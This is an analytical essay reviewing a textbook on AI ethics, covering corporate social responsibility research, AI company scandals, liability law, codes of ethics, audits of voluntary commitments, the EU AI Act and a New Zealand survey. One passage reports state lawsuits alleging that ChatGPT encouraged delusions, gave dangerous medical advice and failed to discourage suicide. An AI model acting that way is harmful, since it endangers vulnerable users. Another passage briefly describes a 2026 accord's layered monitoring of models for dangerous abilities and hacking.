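Bartneck and colleagues suspect that Shell mainly wanted to avoid another Brent Spar, the oil platform whose planned sinking had led to protests and a boycott in 1995. Shell had other motives too. It was under attack over its conduct in Nigeria, and in the 1980s it had lost a gas terminal in the Philippines after a year because a mayor refused the permits. Shell's *Working with communities in the Philippines* gives a more flattering account, in which the company moved the pipeline to protect wildlife and respect burial grounds. Shell also admits there that it made early mistakes, such as assuming that people in Palawan wanted schools and hospitals when they most wanted to get rid of malaria.

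### When a detour pays

The reasoning behind the case is sound even if the figures are not. A $30 million detour that removes all risk of a delay saves money on average if the cost of a delay, multiplied by its probability without the detour, is more than $30 million. With an assumed loss of $100 million, that probability must exceed 30%. If the detour only makes a delay less likely, it must reduce the probability by more than 30 percentage points.

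The result depends on *L*. With a loss of $36 million, the top of the range above, a $30 million precaution pays only if the chance of delay exceeds 83%. But opposition can also stop a project entirely. Herz and colleagues describe a planned gold mine at Esquel in Argentina, which residents rejected in a referendum in 2003. The owner later wrote down the property by $379 million. Against a loss of that size, the same precaution pays at a probability of about 8%. However, Herz and colleagues chose their four examples to make a business case for consent, so the examples are weak evidence of how often communities stop a project.

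### Five studies on whether ethics pays

After discussing Malampaya, Bartneck and colleagues make the general claim that taking on ethical responsibilities has become a competitive advantage. They support it with one sentence and five studies, two of which do not match what they are cited for.

The claim about profits matches its source best. Wang, Dou and Jia (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Corporate Social Responsibility and Corporate Financial Performance*, combined 42 studies and found that companies with more CSR tended to do better financially. The link was stronger in rich countries. They also found that CSR was associated with later financial performance, but financial performance was not associated with later CSR.

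For its claim about innovation and market position, the book cites *Corporate Social Responsibility and Its Effect on Innovation and Firm Performance* (Martinez-Conesa, Soto-Acosta and Palacios-Manzano, 2017), a study of 552 Spanish firms. Firms with more CSR were more innovative and performed better, and innovation accounted for part of the link between CSR and performance. These findings roughly fit the book's claim, but this kind of statistical model assumes the direction of cause and effect rather than testing it.

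The claim about risk management is also supported by evidence, with a qualification the book omits. In *Does Engagement in Corporate Social Responsibility Provide Strategic Insurance-Like Effects?*, Shiu and Yang (2017) found that a long record of CSR reduced the fall in a company's share and bond prices after bad news, but that this protection faded when more bad news followed.

The chapter cites Lins, Servaes and Tamayo (2017) for the claim that CSR improves customer satisfaction. Their paper, *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance*, is about the financial crisis of 2008–2009, when the shares of American companies with high CSR ratings returned four to seven percentage points more than those of companies with low ratings. That is good evidence for the chapter's general argument, but not for the claim about customer satisfaction.

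*How Does Corporate Social Responsibility Contribute to Firm Financial Performance?* by Saeidi, Sofian and colleagues (2015) did measure customer satisfaction, but the book cites it on motivating employees and recruiting talent. The study surveyed 205 Iranian firms. Firms with more CSR had more satisfied customers, but only reputation and competitive advantage explained the link between CSR and financial performance. Bartneck and his co-authors probably swapped two references in the rush of the book sprint. Swapping them back would support the claim about customers but leave the one about employees without any support.

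Profit might instead cause CSR. The timing result of Wang and his co-authors counts against this, but *Corporate Social and Financial Performance* (Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, 2003) had found influence in both directions across 52 studies. *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer, 2015) addressed this problem by comparing companies whose shareholders narrowly passed a CSR proposal with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected one. Such close votes are decided almost by chance, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Companies where the proposal passed gained nearly 2% in share value and later earned more. This is the strongest evidence that CSR can cause profit, though it only covers companies whose shareholders were almost evenly split.

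Corporate social responsibility (CSR) probably has a small effect on financial performance on average. Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh (2009), in *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?*, combined 251 studies and found a correlation of about 0.11, so CSR accounts for roughly 1% of the differences in financial performance. Misconduct that became public was the one clear exception, and it hurt companies more. The evidence therefore supports the chapter's warning about scandals more than its claim that good works raise profits.

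### Doing right for the money

If Shell moved its pipeline to avoid trouble, a strict deontologist would give it no moral credit, just as Kant gave none to a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. A consequentialist would approve of the move because it left the burial grounds intact.

A consequentialist should still worry about the motive, because it affects what the company does next time. If Shell had put the chance of a costly delay at 20% rather than 40%, the same calculation would have led it to lay the pipe through the sacred waters. Something similar happened at Sitio Agusuhin, where about 142 families had to leave their homes to make way for the dry dock. Shell paid for training and social programmes but refused to raise the compensation for their houses above the official valuation, and some residents remained unhappy with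 the compensation.

Proponents of order ethics, Lütge's own school of business ethics, reply that a company that behaves well at its own expense may lose out to a competitor that doesn't, so society should write rules that make good conduct profitable. On this view, a profit motive is nothing to be ashamed of. But the business case for good conduct then depends on good rules, and chapter 6 says much less about those than about the financial rewards of good conduct without them.

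### AI and data companies in trouble

The chapter's nearest example of a scandal at an AI company is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. Bartneck and colleagues write that the scandal greatly damaged Facebook's reputation. The financial damage was less clear. Facebook's shares fell by about 18% in March 2018 but had recovered by mid-May. They fell sharply again in July, when the company forecast slower growth and gave privacy changes as one of several reasons. A year later, Facebook paid a fine of $5 billion, less than a tenth of its 2018 revenue. Cambridge Analytica closed within two months of the scandal breaking.

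Cruise, the self-driving car company owned by General Motors, is a better example of the mechanism. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's permit and accused it of withholding information about the accident. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a criminal fine of $500,000, a trivial sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. Losing the permit and the regulators' trust did far more harm, and the book's list of three channels omits this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

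Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented companions, was once valued at more than $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism (October 2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of its earlier value, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI, December 2026). The sale still needs court approval.

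The lawsuits are only one possible cause of the company's collapse. Google hired its founders in 2024, and in late 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats and lost part of its audience as a result. The ban was partly a response to the lawsuits and public criticism, so the causes are hard to separate. Users' privacy also became an issue in the sale. TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026) that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats. The company says the buyer will receive user data, except that of minors.

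It is not yet clear whether scandal will hurt OpenAI's business. Eight American states sued the company on 14 October 2026; Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. More than a dozen private suits make similar claims. OpenAI says that its protections for young users lead the industry. In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), two weeks before the eight states sued, the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users, up from over 800 million a year earlier. The earlier suits and bad publicity had evidently not stopped its growth, so if the allegations are true, it will be up to the courts to penalize the company.

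### Safety rules, insurance and strict liability

Bartneck and colleagues propose three ways to manage these risks: better safety rules, changes to insurance, and voluntary action beyond the law. Their example of voluntary action is DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises not collecting users' data. They leave open whether it can displace Google. By 2025 it still handled less than 1% of searches worldwide, so privacy can support a business without forcing the market leader to change.

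"An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI" asks students whether insurance for self-driving cars should be compulsory. Britain had already made it compulsory in a 2018 law. Under that law, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim first, without waiting for companies to settle whose software failed, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

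Chapter 5 discusses strict liability, which obliges a company to pay for harm even if it did nothing wrong. Bartneck and his co-authors think it suits AI because harm may be unforeseeable and even programmers may not know how a system reached its result. Two of their examples are inaccurate. The American vaccine compensation programme is a public fund paid for by a tax on vaccines, and it largely shields manufacturers from lawsuits. The amended Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which they credit with helping to shift liability from drivers to manufacturers, permitted certain automated driving systems but did not settle who pays for a crash.

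The EU has since moved in the direction they favoured. Its new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court may presume the defect or the causal link if the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. Makers can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale through updates or continued learning.

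Such a rule addresses a weakness of relying on reputation, because a victim can claim compensation even if no newspaper reports the case. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Discrimination on its own does not count, so the directive would not help someone who was refused a loan by a biased program.

### Jobs

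Chapter 6 ends with a risk to workers, mass unemployment, which Bartneck and colleagues doubt AI will cause. Automation has gone on since the Industrial Revolution, and new jobs have replaced the old ones. In 1964, 1978 and 2017, the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran covers about robots taking people's work. Bartneck and colleagues argue that if such predictions were true, unemployment would already be high in technologically advanced countries.

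The forecast they criticise, by Frey and Osborne, was about jobs that machines might become able to do over the following decades, so low unemployment in 2019 could not refute it. Past false alarms are better evidence, but they were about machines that could do far fewer kinds of work than current AI.

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios (November 2026) described in *1m+ missing jobs*, gives a more mixed picture. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, so the book is still right about total employment. But the white-collar gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and a graduate who takes a warehouse job instead of an office job does not appear in the unemployment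 figures that the book uses as its test. The report names AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could also explain part of the gap.

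## Codes of ethics and regulation: experiments, audits and a national survey

After arguing that ethical conduct pays, Bartneck and colleagues caution that companies can do a lot on their own but "cannot do everything". They point to banking, where tight regulation leaves banks little room for initiative, and think AI could end up in a similar position. Because people can hardly argue with an algorithm or appeal against its decisions, they say AI needs its own ethical guidelines, even if these cannot solve every problem.

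The comparison with banks does not support this conclusion. Banks have little discretion because laws already regulate their conduct, whereas in 2019 hardly any law dealt specifically with AI. If people cannot appeal against an algorithm, the obvious remedy is a right of appeal, which a guideline can recommend but not guarantee.

Bartneck and his co-authors trust guidelines because they see ethics as soft law, which companies follow to protect their reputation. In section 3.5 they reject the view that ethics starts where the law ends, since laws against pollution and cartels also serve ethical purposes. Some companies even use ethics as a selling point, as with fair trade coffee. Chapter 12, however, reports that industry wants clear rules, because companies may avoid AI if they don't know what the law will require. Guidelines that leave problems open cannot give them that certainty.

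### The AI4People principles

The AI4People group, which included Lütge, published its five principles in 2018. Four of them come from medical ethics. The fifth, explicability, means that someone can understand how a system works and someone can be held accountable for it. In its simplest form, accountability requires log files, like those of an aircraft's flight recorder.

Ethical principles are sometimes easy to apply. According to the book, a robot that respects autonomy should let its owner go rock climbing, but it should not help a child who tells it to pull his sister's hair. Justice is harder to apply. The book's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found it biased against black defendants in a Florida county. The developers replied that the journalists had ignored different rates of reoffending.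 The book cites a mathematical proof that shows why neither side could win this argument outright.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, but only 20 of 100 in group B. A program labels 50 people in A as high risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in B, of whom 12 reoffend. The label is equally reliable in both groups, because 60% of the people who receive it reoffend. But the program has wrongly labelled 20 of the 50 people in A who do not reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in B (10%). When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise both the reliability of the label and the rates of error. A developer who promises to be just still has to choose which of the two to equalise, and the principle provides no rule for choosing.

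### The German code for automated driving

The German code is more specific. A committee of 14, again including Lütge, worked on it from July 2016 and presented 20 guidelines in June 2017. Bartneck and colleagues mention Lütge's role in both codes in his biography, but not where they describe the codes.

The committee wanted liability to move from the driver to the manufacturer and the software company whenever the car drives itself. The car would therefore need a recorder that shows who was in control at each moment. If an accident is unavoidable, the software must not choose victims by personal features such as age or sex. It may follow a general rule that reduces the number of injuries, but it must not weigh individual victims against each other.

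Those last two requirements are hard to reconcile. The authors try to do so by contrasting a car's software with a German law that would have allowed the state to shoot down hijacked planes. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006. The law would have sacrificed known passengers to save others, whereas the software lowers the risk for everyone, and nobody knows in advance whom it will harm. They compare this to vaccination. The distinction works when the engineer writes the software, but it is weaker at the moment of the crash, when the car's sensors have picked out a particular pedestrian.

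The code had no legal force, but German legislators adopted part of it in a 2021 law on autonomous driving, which forbids software from weighing human lives by personal characteristics. Liability changed less than the committee wanted. The car's registered keeper must still compensate victims regardless of fault, though the keeper's insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

### Do programmers follow a code?

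The book cites no evidence that codes change what engineers do, but an experiment testing this had appeared three months before the book sprint. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version. They told the others only that it was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations, such as deciding how much data to collect about users.

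The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers left out students who had barely looked at the code. In one situation, which resembled the Volkswagen fraud, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) chose to build software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

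The experiment does not prove that codes are useless. In groups of this size, a difference of less than about 19 percentage points on one question could easily be due to chance, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what a code adds to a general appeal to ethics. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no effect. Murphy-Hill told his university, NC State (2018), that keeping a good code up to date was still admirable.

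Knowing about a scandal may work better. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case chose to build the cheating software, and the other students were significantly more willing to. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so students who follow the news may have been more careful to begin with. Still, the result slightly supports the book's use of company scandals to teach ethics.

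### Auditing companies' promises

A code for individual programmers may fail because their managers make the important decisions. Promises by whole companies avoid that problem. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. For example, they promised to let outsiders test their models for dangers and to protect model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which a thief would need to copy it.

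In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

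The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Apple also signed only in July 2024, about five months before the cut-off, while the first seven companies had nearly a year and a half. A high score does not show that the promise made any difference, because a company might have done the same things without it. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, saying that many were vague, some made little sense for companies that hardly develop models, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

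### Ethics washing and Facebook's money

Critics speak of "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical statements to improve its image or ward off regulation without changing what it does. The charge became relevant to Lütge, one of the book's authors, in January 2019, weeks before the book sprint, when Facebook announced that it would fund a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) with him as director. Quiñonero Candela (2019), in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, put the initial grant at $7.5 million over five years. TUM quoted Lütge as saying that the institute aimed to provide guidelines for society, industry and legislators, which is close to what the book calls for.

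Virginia Dignum, who had worked with Lütge on guidelines for AI, warned universities about ethics washing, though she said she did not know enough to judge this case. Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher in Paris, welcomed industry funding for ethics but said it should not serve as "absolution". Lütge replied in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019) that a written agreement left the institute free to research whatever it liked. He said the money would pay for temporary researchers rather than permanent professors, so the institute would have less need to please Facebook to get more, and that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board.

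He also defended the arrangement on principle, seeing nothing unethical in Facebook gaining a better reputation if the research makes algorithms fairer or safer. He conceded that companies sometimes fund academic guidance to avoid regulation, but said that Facebook could not fund the research and then ignore its findings.

This is a consequentialist defence, so it depends on what the research achieves and on how free the researchers are. According to Biometric Update's *Facebook and Technical University of Munich launch Institute for Ethics*, Facebook would offer an industry perspective on research proposals. Knowledge (XXG)'s *TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology* adds that Facebook could stop paying after the first $1.5 million without giving a reason, and that the contract required Lütge to be the director, but this page appears to be a copy of a Wikipedia article and so is a weak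 source. If these claims are right, the institute had more reason to please Facebook than his reply suggests.

The book names the institute in his biography but doesn't mention its funder, Facebook. It does criticize Facebook, though, bringing up the Cambridge Analytica scandal and wrongly claiming that the company owns its users' photos. A preference for guidelines over detailed regulation would suit Facebook, but nothing in the text shows that the money influenced it.

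### The case for letting companies go first

Voluntary rules have advantages. Companies know their own systems better than legislators do and can act sooner. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a goal, follow the same standards in several countries, and aim to do more than minimize legal risk. Legislators can then turn what works into law. Something similar happened in the United States, where President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI "built on the voluntary commitments", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the commitments formally remained in place.

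Bartneck and colleagues unintentionally give a better example. In chapter 4 they describe a 2017 German law that threatens social networks with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove illegal hate speech. As evidence that the networks made progress, they cite a European Commission statement from February 2019. But the Commission was reporting on a voluntary code that it had agreed with Facebook, Twitter and other companies in 2016. Under that code, the share of hate speech reported by testers that the companies removed rose from 28% to 72%.

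The German fines and the fear of an EU law may well have contributed, so voluntary action does not deserve all the credit. But unlike the promises to the White House, this code was regularly checked by organisations across Europe, which reported posts to the companies and counted how many the companies removed.

### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 without waiting to see whether voluntary codes would work. The Act is the kind of detailed regulation that the book considered unnecessary. The computer scientist Lensen explains in *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’* that the Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few uses, sets strict duties such as risk assessments and human oversight for high-risk ones, and imposes very few requirements on the rest.

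The rules take effect in stages. Those for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans, for example on social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT |
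| August 2026 | Duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot; power to fine makers of general-purpose models |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit checks |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices |

For a large company, the highest fines, which apply to banned uses, are €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to a bank whose software rejects loan applicants, although biased credit decisions are one of the main examples in chapter 4.

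The Act also uses a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which makers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they meet their legal duties. This is stronger than soft law as the book describes it, because a company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, still has to obey the Act.

### The White House accord

The United States has returned to relying on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

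*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. The text leaves open whether the measures should eventually become law.

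The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will also aim to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

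This is more precise than the promises of 2023, and auditors can examine security measures that a company keeps from the public. But if the companies don't release the auditors' reports, outsiders still won't be able to tell which ones kept their promises. Five of the six companies also signed in 2023, and two of those five, Meta and Nvidia, scored zero for the security of their model weights.

Industry still wants clear rules, as the book says, but its reasons may be mixed. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation. The same companies want exemptions from competition law so that they can agree on limits to AI development. An agreement like this could make AI safer, but it could also protect the companies from competitors.

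### What New Zealanders wanted

The book says that society should debate the rules for AI but gives no evidence of what the public wants. Bartneck and two psychologists published some in 2023, using answers from 47,951 adults in the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study, a long-running survey that recruits from the electoral roll. Participants rated their support for "strict regulation limiting the development and use of Artificial Intelligence" from 1 to 7 between late 2018 and mid-2019, the period in which the book sprint took place.

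Women, older people, parents, religious people and people in poorer or rural areas were more likely to support strict regulation. So were single people, those born in New Zealand and those without European ancestry. People who scored higher on agreeableness, neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and other negative emotions) and honesty–humility were also more supportive, while those more open to new experiences were less supportive. Education and job security made no significant difference after the researchers accounted for the other factors.

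All of these links were weak. The coefficient for age, for example, was 0.078. If two people differ in age by about 14 years (one standard deviation) but are alike in every other measured respect, the older one's support is on average 0.078 standard deviations higher. If we assume that the answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference would be about 0.12 points on the seven-point scale. With nearly 48,000 participants, even a difference this small is very unlikely to be due to chance. Personality explained only 1.6% of the variation in support, and all the factors together just over 5%.

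Part of the unexplained variation is probably noise, because the researchers had only one question and could not average out misreadings or passing moods. The question also combines several issues, so someone who wants strict rules for AI in hiring but no limits on research has no good way to answer it. The survey did not define AI, and participants answered more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so many of them may have been thinking of AI in films.

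The survey also did not ask respondents for their reasons. Bartneck suggested in RNZ's *Study suggests disadvantaged most want AI safeguards imposed* (2023) that agreeable people might want regulation because they care about fairness for others. This is plausible but untested. Bartneck wrote in *New Zealanders respond to strict regulation of artificial intelligence* that the study would inform policy makers and technology companies. The New Zealand government nevertheless chose a "light touch" in its July 2025 AI strategy, with voluntary guidance for businesses. Lensen contrasts this with a survey in which 66% of New Zealanders said the effects of AI made them nervous.

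The 2023 paper is more sceptical of voluntary ethics than the book. It cites the researcher Thilo Hagendorff for the view that ethical frameworks have no practical consequences and often serve as marketing. Hagendorff relied on the experiment on the ACM code when he argued that guidelines hardly affect programmers, so his view is not independent support for that experiment. His view is also too strong as a general claim, since German legislators turned part of the driving code into law.

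Bartneck and his two co-authors also argue that regulation need not prevent a prosperous future. They point to medicine and air traffic, where strict rules protect people. They encourage engineers to treat regulation of AI as a challenge. Public authorities approve new drugs and aircraft before companies may sell them, and can withdraw approval later. The comparison supports much more detailed regulation than the guidelines Bartneck and his earlier co-authors had in mind in 2019.
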